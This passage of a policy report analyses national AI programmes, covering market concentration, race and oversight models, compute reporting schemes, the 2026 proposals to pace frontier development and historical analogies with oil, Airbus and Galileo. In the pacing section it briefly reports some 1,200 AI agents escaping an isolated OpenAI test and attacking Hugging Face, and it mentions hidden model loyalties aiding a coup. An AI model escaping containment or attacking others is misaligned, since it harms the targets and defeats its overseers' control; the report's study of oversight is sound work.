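| China | Companies and the state; companies operate | Domestic and foreign chips; domestic models | About half a year behind in cyber capabilities | The state and the developers | Many domestic models, few foreign ones |

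### Concentration inside each country

Market share data from before and after these programmes are scarce, so the comparison must rely mostly on the number of suppliers. South Korea's market for AI models has become less concentrated. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Upstage and Motif have since joined them with competitive models. The companies that lost in the tournament can continue without state support.

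South Korea's public support is narrowing from five teams to two. The ministry is also considering incentives for finalists that join the frontier programme, which could give the same companies both sets of subsidies. Smaller companies have trouble entering. In *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026), a start-up official said that forming and running a large consortium was itself a heavy burden.

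Some companies in the competition also supply computing power to their rivals. In the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and provided them to the other three teams. SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) advertises the company's cluster as a supplier to the project. SK Telecom can therefore earn money from subsidies to its rivals, and those rivals depend on it for machines.

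Plans for new data centres are even more concentrated. South Korea announced 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, with 5 gigawatts from SK Group, 2.4 from GS Group and 1 from Naver. SK's share would be 60%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the planned capacity would be about 4,500. SK is also responsible for the next 10 gigawatts, due by 2035, which would raise its share to 82% and the index to about 6,800.

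These are plans, and they leave out data centres that other Korean companies already own or will build. Kan and colleagues also expect SK and the others to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, Korea now rents compute from large American companies and could end up renting mainly from one Korean group. That group has agreed to buy Nvidia chips for 2 of its first 5 gigawatts. Korean customers would have more choice if they could still use foreign clouds.

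Switzerland's Apertus adds a supplier without removing any. Abu Dhabi's government has at least two American cloud suppliers, but its goal of moving all government operations to sovereign clouds could leave other companies with little public business. The EU's rules would similarly limit sensitive work to European companies that qualify, excluding the largest suppliers. This could increase concentration in that part of the market even if it reduced American control.

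China does without most foreign models and still has vigorous competition at home. Its market of 1.4 billion people is large enough to support several developers, unlike the markets in the earlier example of ten isolated monopolies. Ticino's and Abu Dhabi's own populations are too small for this, and a country the size of South Korea may find it expensive.

### How much five programmes can prove

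All five programmes are prominent, and most have rich governments behind them. The selection leaves out projects that governments announced and then quietly dropped, which would make national AI look worse, and small successes outside the news, which would make it look better. A different choice of countries could also change the conclusions about dependence. Malaysia, for example, hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that neither the United States nor China alone can cut it off, though its data may be exposed to the laws of both.

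It is also hard to know what would have happened without public money. Motif trained its model with access to 768 B200 chips, the same number that the Korean government was providing in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the state supplied them. If so, the programme probably helped create a strong new competitor before eliminating it from the tournament. SK Telecom was developing language models long before the tournament and might have built something like A.X K1 anyway. DeepL might have moved to Amazon under any European policy.

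Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the systems they describe. SK Telecom and Upstage chose which models to compare with their own, and Oracle and Nvidia described their own cloud. The Korean ministry's scores are more useful because they include results unfavourable to the programme, but they measure how good the models were in August 2026, not whether hospitals and ministries would choose them or could keep using them if foreign services stopped.

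## Models of races, oversight and shared failures

A national AI project can affect people in other countries by pushing other developers to hurry, giving regulators one more organisation to watch, or keeping a service running when other systems fail. National programmes are too few and too new for anyone to measure these effects, so researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out their likely direction.

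### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

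Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a competitor succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a competitor is worth se. The price is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the price:

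se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

This is the equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, it is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. More teams make the race more dangerous because of how they change the effect of cutting safety. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many competitors it has, but with more competitors the team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the extra risk.

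Hostility matters as much as the number of teams, since the formula multiplies the two. Two teams with e = 1 are as dangerous as four with e = 0.5. A government that turns commercial competition into a contest between nations could therefore increase the danger even if the number of teams stays the same.

### When extra teams add no danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two sets of assumptions.

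| Importance of skill and hostility | What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% | 38% |

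When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five makes the race safer. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. But every team takes fewer precautions as the number of competitors grows, and with ten teams this effect outweighs the first.

AI developers today are closest to the case where everyone's capability is known, because public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. In this case, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing to the second-place team. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams add danger because they tend to narrow that gap.

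This result depends on all the teams drawing their capability from the same range, which most national programmes do not. Adding ten projects that all rank below second place does not change the gap between the top two teams. A team that abandons every precaution gains only one point, so a team more than one point behind the leader can't win even if the leader is completely cautious. SK Telecom is probably that far behind, since it trained A.X K1 with about 1/250 of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The Swiss universities behind Apertus are not trying to win.

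A national project could join the race later if its government spent enough, as South Korea may do with its planned frontier programme. Weaker systems can cause harm without winning, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack, but the model counts only disasters that the winner causes. It also assumes a single finish line, whereas the lead in AI has changed many times. The percentages in the table therefore show which changes make a race more or less dangerous, and are not forecasts.

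In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This is a problem for regulators, because publishing test results could make a race more dangerous by showing developers how close their competitors are. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

### One Western project or several

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western developers merged. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work.

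A merger would end competition between Western companies, but it might not reduce racing much. Groups within the merged project could still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because developers look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A merged project could increase the American lead by combining the West's computing power, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause.

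Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have a strong reason to sell good models widely and cheaply, and a sole project would lack that reason. Fewer outside experts would be able to spot malpractice, including the hidden loyalties that could help someone stage a coup. The government could require the project to let other companies adapt and resell its models, but it could later drop that requirement.

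Merging projects could make model theft more or less likely. Suppose each of three projects has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 27% (1 − 0.9³), so a merged project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 27%. It would have more money for security and probably more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder.

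Forethought tentatively concludes that merging frontier projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. This conclusion does not support having ten frontier projects instead of three, because a tenth would add less outside expertise for checking the leader than a second or third does, and would give thieves another target. A national project that only adapts open-weight models has little worth stealing, but its staff may lack the expertise to check the leaders.

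### Whether states gain by racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether even a powerful state benefits from trying to reach AGI first. It starts with the usual case for racing, a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

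Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this understates the cost when both race. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one arrives. Research on making AI follow its developers' intentions also addresses only some of the dangers. For example, even an AI that worked exactly as intended might, by locating nuclear submarines, lead a government to think it could destroy an enemy's weapons in a first strike. They therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race.

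That change does not remove the dilemma, because a state still gets more by racing (1) than by being the only one to hold back (0). The argument also depends on their second point, that the prize for winning may be smaller than it looks. The winner might need a very large lead to dominate everyone else, and competitors could prevent that lead by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

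Suppose this lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A state that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the exact threshold means little. But once the prize is small enough, each state's decision depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back, and governments can build that trust through agreements and inspections.

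A close competitor therefore has two opposite effects. It leaves the leader less room for precautions, as in the race model, but it also makes world domination less likely, so a state has less to lose by coming second. Hostility determines which effect is stronger. If the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety in the race model is only 0.2 when hostility (e) is 1, but reaches the maximum when e is 0.2. A strong European or Korean developer would be more dangerous if governments saw second place as a catastrophe.

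Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. By this definition, a country that builds a cloud for its hospitals is not racing, even if its ministers talk about an AI race.

### Concentration as an aid to oversight

Concentrated supply gives a regulator fewer companies to deal with. Sastry and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that much of the compute for frontier models was in relatively few data centres, with chips from even fewer manufacturers. Governments could keep an international register of these chips, require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or require several parties to approve risky runs.

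*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains how the reporting could work. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities. Cloud companies would do the same for anyone using more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. They could measure usage without reading customers' data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days perform about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

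A cloud company can also stop a customer's work at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after exporting it. This power makes oversight easier, but it also makes foreign customers fear being cut off. A country that moves its work to its own data centre protects itself from a cut-off and also escapes some of the oversight.

The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute. All five are American, so one government could impose a rule covering that share. Covering the rest would involve dozens of companies and many governments. A register based on chip sales would still include national systems that use Nvidia chips, but a country with its own chip industry could stay out of it. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying countries chips gives them a reason to build such an industry.

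Most national models would fall below a threshold meant for the frontier. SK Telecom used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train A.X K1, a fiftieth of the American threshold. Such a threshold makes sense if the danger comes mainly from the largest models, but it works less well for specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and a similar model for designing viruses could be dangerous with that little compute.

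Easier oversight by one government can also mean less oversight by others. When the US government asked American developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the institute lost access to several leading models at once. The request would have been less effective if there had been more strong developers in other countries.

### The developers' calls to slow down

A proposal in September 2026 partly tested whether restraint is easier when there are few developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight, he had two main reasons. The first was that developers had begun to use AI to speed up the development of better AI. The second was that in July about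 1,200 AI agents had escaped from an isolated test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees and check both how it trains its models and the finished products. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with other countries.

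Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. It is hard to imagine the heads of 30 companies doing the same. But Altman and Musk did not endorse the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

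Competitors also take a legal risk if they agree to limit the pace of development. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which American antitrust law forbids. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, so Amodei asked for a waiver. Nine days after his essay appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The suit does not prove that such an agreement exists, but four companies can agree in secret about as easily as in public. Customers would also find it hard to tell a pause for safety from an excuse to spend less on research.

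Governments were less receptive to a slowdown than the executives were. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The Chinese objection has some basis in the plan. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures to stop competitors from copying American models. His plan therefore depends on the leverage that leads other countries to want their own systems. Without those restrictions, a slowdown could erase the leaders' advantage. If the best open-weight models are six months behind, and the leaders work at half speed for a year while everyone else continues as before,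 the gap closes. The leaders make six months' worth of progress in that year and the others make twelve. The gap might close more slowly in practice, because the others learn partly from the leaders' models.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for legislation and Anthropic's own voluntary measures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself, and that it could set a good example on safety from second place. The episode only partly supports the claim about oversight. A few executives could discuss a plan within a day, and two of the most important developers accepted outside evaluators, but it is much easier to promise to admit evaluators than to limit the pace of development.

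### How a few companies can resist or capture oversight

A few large companies may also have more influence over their regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

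Strict rules can protect companies that are already large. If inspections cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, makes this argument against the plan. It also says that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture could lose about $200 million a year by offending the company it inspects.

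A regulator can also come to depend on a company for equipment and staff. In the settlement that brought back Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government computing power for research, and staff to help with testing. Officials who borrow equipment and experts from a developer may hesitate to punish it. A national computing centre could reduce this dependence by giving inspectors their own machines and engineers, although they would still need access to the developer's models.

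Rules are also easier to enforce when there are several suppliers. When the US government suspended Fable 5, most users could move to another model the same evening. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the same order would have stopped far more work, and officials might not have dared to issue it. A regulator is therefore probably in the strongest position when there are a few developers and customers can do without any one of them.

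More national AI systems do not automatically bring more attention to safety. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, found that debates about sovereign AI rarely address large shared dangers such as biological weapons or out-of-control AI agents. Even the suspension of Fable 5, which officials justified on security grounds, mostly made other governments worry about an American kill switch.

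Sastry and colleagues note that overseeing AI through a remote off-switch for chips could also introduce security weaknesses. If every data centre used the same switch so that a regulator could stop a dangerous training run anywhere, an attacker who gained control of it could shut down the computers that hospitals and banks around the world rely on.

### Shared flaws and algorithmic monoculture

Systems that depend on the same part can fail together. Suppose five banks each use a different model to assess loans, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all five banks reject only one good applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the banks use the same model and give it the same information, all five reject one in ten.

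Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this dependence on one algorithm a monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they model two firms hiring from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, so each firm does better by choosing it, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together can end up with worse employees than if both had relied on their recruiters.

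This happens because, when both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets no independent assessment of the candidates. It takes the next person on the same list, after the first firm has already acted on the list's mistakes. If it used its own recruiters, it would often get the person they considered best. This loss can outweigh the benefit of a more accurate ranking.

Governments face a similar choice when they pick a model to adapt. The best open-weight model may be the sensible choice for each of them, but if they all choose it, they all inherit its flaws. At least 14 of the national projects in CNAS's index used Llama. The comparison with hiring is imperfect because governments are not competing for the same applicants, but they still risk making the same mistakes. Nobody prevents this because each government considers only its own results.

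### When more systems prevent a loss of service

A hypothetical example shows how much protection several systems provide. Ten national systems share one supplier, such as the company that maintains their cloud software. In a given year, each system has a 5% chance of failing on its own, and the supplier has a 2% chance of a failure that stops all ten. A user tied to one system avoids an interruption only if both the system and the supplier keep working, so the chance of losing service is:

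1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%

A user who can switch freely among all ten systems loses service only if the supplier fails or all ten fail separately. The second possibility is so unlikely that the total chance of losing service is about 2%.

| Hypothetical arrangement | User's chance of losing service |
|---|---|
| Tied to one system | 6.9% |
| Can switch between two systems with the same supplier | 2.2% |
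| Can switch among ten systems with the same supplier | 2.0% |
| Can switch between two systems with separate suppliers | 0.5% |
| Can switch among ten systems, five on each of two suppliers | 0.04% |

Most of the benefit of adding systems comes from the second one. Going from two systems to ten reduces the risk only from 2.2% to 2.0%, while giving two systems separate suppliers reduces it to 0.5%. Ten isolated national systems don't help a user who can't switch away from the local one, and that user's risk remains 6.9%.

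The example assumes that the remaining systems have room for everyone who switches. If one of two equal-sized systems fails, the other must be able to double its work, whereas if one of ten fails, each of the other nine needs to take on only about 11% more. Having more systems therefore reduces the spare capacity needed, which matters when chips are scarce. Users must also be able to move their data and software quickly, and a hospital that has never practised this may be unable to do it.

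The effects of a shared supplier's failure also depend on what it supplies. If a cloud software company fails, all its customers may lose service within hours, whereas a halt in chip deliveries would leave chip buyers time to respond. If systems share a base model with a hidden flaw, they may appear to work normally while making the same mistakes.

A backup system does not have to be at the frontier. A separately trained model that is a year behind can keep a hospital's records and translations running during an outage, and in the race model it puts no pressure on the leaders to take fewer precautions. A government that insisted on a backup as good as the best American model would create that pressure.

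## Historical comparisons: oil, aircraft and satellite navigation

National AI programmes are only a few years old, but states have tried to reduce foreign control of important goods for much longer. Oil-producing states took over the wells on their territory, European governments paid for a competitor to Boeing, and the European Union built its own navigation satellites to avoid relying on the American GPS. All three efforts have lasted for decades, long enough to see which kinds of dependence ended.

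### How oil-producing states took control

After the Second World War, seven Western companies, including Exxon, Shell and British Petroleum, dominated the oil trade. Paul Stevens of Chatham House, quoted in World Oil's *Energy Issues*, writes that between 1945 and 1970 the large companies controlled nearly all crude production outside the United States and the communist countries, 70% of refining and every important pipeline. Crude moved within these companies or under long-term contracts between them, so a producing country had no open market in which to sell its own oil. A US government paper from the early 1950s, published by the Office of the Historian, alleged that the seven also controlled the patents and know-how for refining.

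Oil companies once had a strong defence against nationalisation. When Mexico took over its oil industry in 1938 and Iran did the same in 1951, the companies isolated both countries from international markets. *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (Kobrin, 1985) argues that this deterred other governments until 1971, when takeovers in North Africa showed that such sanctions no longer worked. By then, supplies were tightening and exporters had begun to coordinate through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, according to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014).

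Some kinds of control changed hands much faster than others. The profit shares below are from a study that Andersen and Ross cite, and the other figures are from MERIP's *OPEC's Decade* (1984), a review of the industry by two consultants.

| Part of the industry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| International companies' share of oil production | 94% (1970) | 41% (1981) |
| Of which the seven largest | 61% (1970) | 22% (1981) |
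| Producing governments' share of oil profits | 50% (early 1960s) | 98% (1974) |
| State companies' share of refined product sales | About 10% (early 1970s) | About 20% (early 1980s) |

Refining lagged furthest behind, with the OPEC countries still holding less than 8% of the non-communist world's refining capacity in the early 1980s. Foreign companies also kept control of operations and technology in most producing countries, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Control & influences on world oil price*.

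The companies also kept their customers and bought back much of the oil they no longer owned. In 1982 these purchases raised the seven companies' share of non-communist output from 22% to 37%, and smaller private companies handled another 24%. The five American companies among the seven earned $3.8 billion in 1972 and $9.1 billion in 1982, about a seventh of all Fortune 500 profits in both years.

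OPEC governments took over oil pricing in 1973 and 1974 but could not keep control of it. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Oil Markets and Prices* attributes the collapse of fixed prices in 1985 to competition from new producers outside OPEC. In 1982, when oil companies thought Nigeria was charging too much, they took little of its oil and bought elsewhere.

The change in ownership has lasted. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, estimates that the large international companies own less than 13% of oil and gas production, while national companies own more than half.

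If each company is counted separately, the seven firms contributed at least 532 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 1970 (61²/7) and at least 69 in 1981. State companies added to the 1981 total, and OPEC governments set prices together. The OPEC countries produced over 65% of non-communist oil in the early 1970s, so if they count as one seller, the index is above 4,200. Importing countries could buy from more sellers than before, but the real price of oil rose by more than 400% in a decade. Refining and expertise stayed with much the same companies.

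### Who gained inside the producing countries

The richest OPEC states with small populations spent their new income on housing, schools and medical care. MERIP also describes prestige projects, corruption and huge private fortunes for people with contacts in the regimes. Much of the money returned to the West through overpriced construction contracts and luxury imports.

*NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* (Mahdavi, 2020) finds that nationalisation also benefited rulers, raising the state's share of oil revenue and making both leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. However, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) finds that from 1960 to 2006 governments nationalised more often when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Weak institutions can also keep a ruler in office, so nationalisation may not explain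 the whole difference in survival. Reviewers in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* thought Mahdavi should also pay more attention to pressures from abroad.

Andersen and Ross found that countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. An earlier study by Haber and Menaldo, using data going back to 1800, had found no evidence that oil kept countries from becoming democratic. But for most of that period foreign companies took most of the oil profits, so governments had little oil money to strengthen themselves with.

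The size of the effect is uncertain. In one version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If the effect starts in 1984 instead of 1980, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also say the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove that it was the cause.

Still, this is some of the best historical evidence for the relocation argument. Foreign companies lost leverage over the producing countries, and many citizens of those countries found their rulers harder to remove. The evidence applies mainly to national AI systems that make large profits for the state, but most current ones cost the state money.

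### Comparing sovereign oil with sovereign AI

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare companies that sell sovereign AI with the Western oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Their most convincing parallel concerns expertise. Oil-producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalisation, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while research and engineering stayed abroad. British oil companies ran training programmes, but these aimed to make workers more productive rather than to prepare them to run the industry.

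Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models relies heavily on its own NeMo software. NeMo is open-source, but using it in a commercial product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, licences for a cluster of 4,000 GPUs would cost $18 million a year. The parallel is incomplete because much of what a developer learns about training models also applies to other suppliers' tools. SK Telecom's engineers, for example, trained their models from scratch, so they know far more than how to operate a supplier's machine.

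Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much expertise a supplier passes on. Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Aramco, introduced a score that rates suppliers on the Saudis they train, the salaries they pay Saudis and the research they do in the country. A government buying an AI data centre could put similar targets in the contract.

Yew and colleagues also compare the encryption and other "sovereignty controls" that American cloud companies sell to the royalty formulas that the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used in its disputes with Iran. Those formulas turned an argument about who should control the oil into a technical one about how to divide the money. This comparison is weaker, because a royalty formula gave Iran no control over the oil, while holding the encryption keys gives a customer some control over its data.

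### Airbus and the market for large aircraft

In 1965 the French, British and German governments set up a working group on a wide-body airliner. Two years later they agreed to pay the airliner's entire development cost, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus Took Off*, and in 1970 the project became the consortium Airbus Industrie. Spain and the Netherlands soon joined. The British government had withdrawn by then, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed to design the wings. It spent £35 million on machine tools and received a £35 million loan from Germany.

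Public support for Airbus continued long after its first aircraft. According to American Compass (2023), the World Trade Organization (WTO) found in 2010 that Airbus had received over €1 billion for research between 1986 and 2005, over €1 billion for infrastructure such as factories and longer runways, and billions of dollars in share transfers and new capital. Airbus also received "launch aid", government loans for developing new aircraft. ITIF (2018), an American think tank, puts the total at $22 billion. Airbus repays launch aid from sales, so if that figure counts the loans in full, it overstates the cost to taxpayers. The WTO also found that Boeing had received illegal subsidies.

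Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after the consortium began. Boeing had bought its main American competitor, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, which left two large manufacturers. Two equal firms give a concentration index of 5,000, compared with 10,000 if Boeing had been alone. But Airbus had also taken customers from McDonnell Douglas, which might otherwise have survived, and the world would then still have had two manufacturers, both American. The effect on the number of manufacturers is therefore uncertain, but Airbus clearly ended the possibility that one government could command them all.

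Airlines could choose between Boeing and Airbus because European governments did not close their markets to Boeing and because Airbus sold its aircraft around the world. Works in Progress considers Airbus's focus on customers the biggest reason for its success. A national AI company with a guaranteed domestic market would have less reason to focus on its customers.

Airbus still depended on American parts. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it revoked both Boeing's and Airbus's licences to sell aircraft to Iran. Airbus needed a licence because its aircraft contain so many American components, including engines on some models. National AI systems that run on Nvidia chips have the same weakness.

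### Galileo and GPS

The US military runs GPS and lets anyone use the civilian signal for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate. European governments worried that the US could degrade or withhold the signal in a crisis, and wanted a larger share of the satellite industry. In 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a system under civilian control.

The European Commission expected private companies to pay much of the cost of Galileo, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007 and the EU took on the full cost. The system has cost roughly €10 billion. It began its first services in December 2016, eight years later than planned.

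For most people, Galileo supplements GPS rather than replacing it. The EU and the United States agreed in 2004 to make their civilian signals compatible, so an ordinary phone can use both. They also agreed to keep Galileo's signals separate from the American military signal, so American forces could jam Galileo in a war without jamming their own signal. The first major test of the fallback came in July 2019, when Galileo failed for about six days and phones that used both systems continued to work with GPS.

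GPS was never quite a monopoly, because Russia runs GLONASS, and China has since completed BeiDou. Market share is not a very useful measure here, because all four systems are free and one phone can use them at the same time. Galileo's main benefit was that users in each country gained a second system without losing the first. The second system provides only partial protection, because GPS and Galileo share some frequencies and one jammer can block both.

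Galileo also depended on foreign rockets. Russian Soyuz rockets launched many of its satellites until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 Europe paid SpaceX, an American company, to launch four more. Pooling also made Britain dependent on its partners, which became clear when it lost access to Galileo's encrypted government service after leaving the EU, despite having helped to pay for the system.

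### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Oil companies depended on the host country for access to its oilfields, which could not be moved. As Yew and colleagues acknowledge, oil companies were paying for a resource, whereas AI companies are selling one. If one country does not buy Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can sell them to another, and it will easily find a buyer while accelerators are scarce. Governments can bargain with land, electricity and data, but AI companies can usually find these elsewhere.

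A government could seize a foreign company's data centre, as others have seized oilfields, but newer chips would soon outperform the seized ones, whereas an oilfield can produce for decades. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a seized data centre that started with 5% of the total would have 1.5% after one year and 0.14% after three. It might still translate documents for a ministry if it could run without the supplier's updates, but it would soon be too small to train a frontier model.

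Airbus also had more time to catch up than a new AI developer would. *Industrial Policy and International Competition* notes that the Boeing 707 and the DC-8 came out in the late 1950s and sold well until the early 1970s. A newcomer could spend years designing an aircraft and still find a market for it, whereas an AI model may lead for only a few weeks. The sums in AI are also much larger. The $22 billion that ITIF attributes to Airbus, spread over decades and not adjusted for inflation, equals about 11 days of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

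Galileo is a better comparison for a country that wants a fallback and does not need to lead. But a satellite signal can serve any number of receivers, so Galileo could take over from GPS immediately, whereas an AI reserve needs enough chips for everyone who switches to it. Receivers can also combine signals automatically because every satellite system provides the same kind of measurement. Two language models may give different answers, so a hospital would have to test its software with both.

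All three cases succeeded on their own terms, but governments have also backed many failures. Works in Progress describes a short-haul jet that attracted few customers because airlines preferred cheap propeller aircraft, and the project collapsed when state aid ended in 1977. Singh and Sengupta compare AI with two other technologies, electricity grids and the internet, which began largely under state control and outgrew it as networks spread across borders. A government that found those comparisons more convincing might fund shared standards and connections with its neighbours before paying for a national producer.

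## Proposals between a few global firms and isolated national systems

Hardly anyone who writes about AI sovereignty wants a country to build everything itself. Even *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2026), an essay in favour of independence, accepts that only the United States and China can aspire to a fully sovereign stack. Writers disagree about which parts a country should control, which it should share with partners, and which it can safely buy.

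The proposals are easier to compare by asking what would happen if a foreign supplier suddenly refused service. The equipment already installed determines what still runs the next day, local staff's ability to maintain it determines what still runs after a year, and replacing the chips depends on who will sell new ones. It also matters who refuses, because a customer dropped by one American company can go to another, but a US government order could stop both from supplying it.

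### Choosing which layers to control

CSET recommends "strategic partial sovereignty", which means deliberately planning the kind of partial stack that most countries already have. A government first decides why it wants control, then picks the layers that serve that purpose. Singapore wants models that represent Southeast Asia's languages, so it pays for its own models and uses both American and Chinese clouds. A government that mainly fears being cut off from foreign suppliers would need machines it can run alone.

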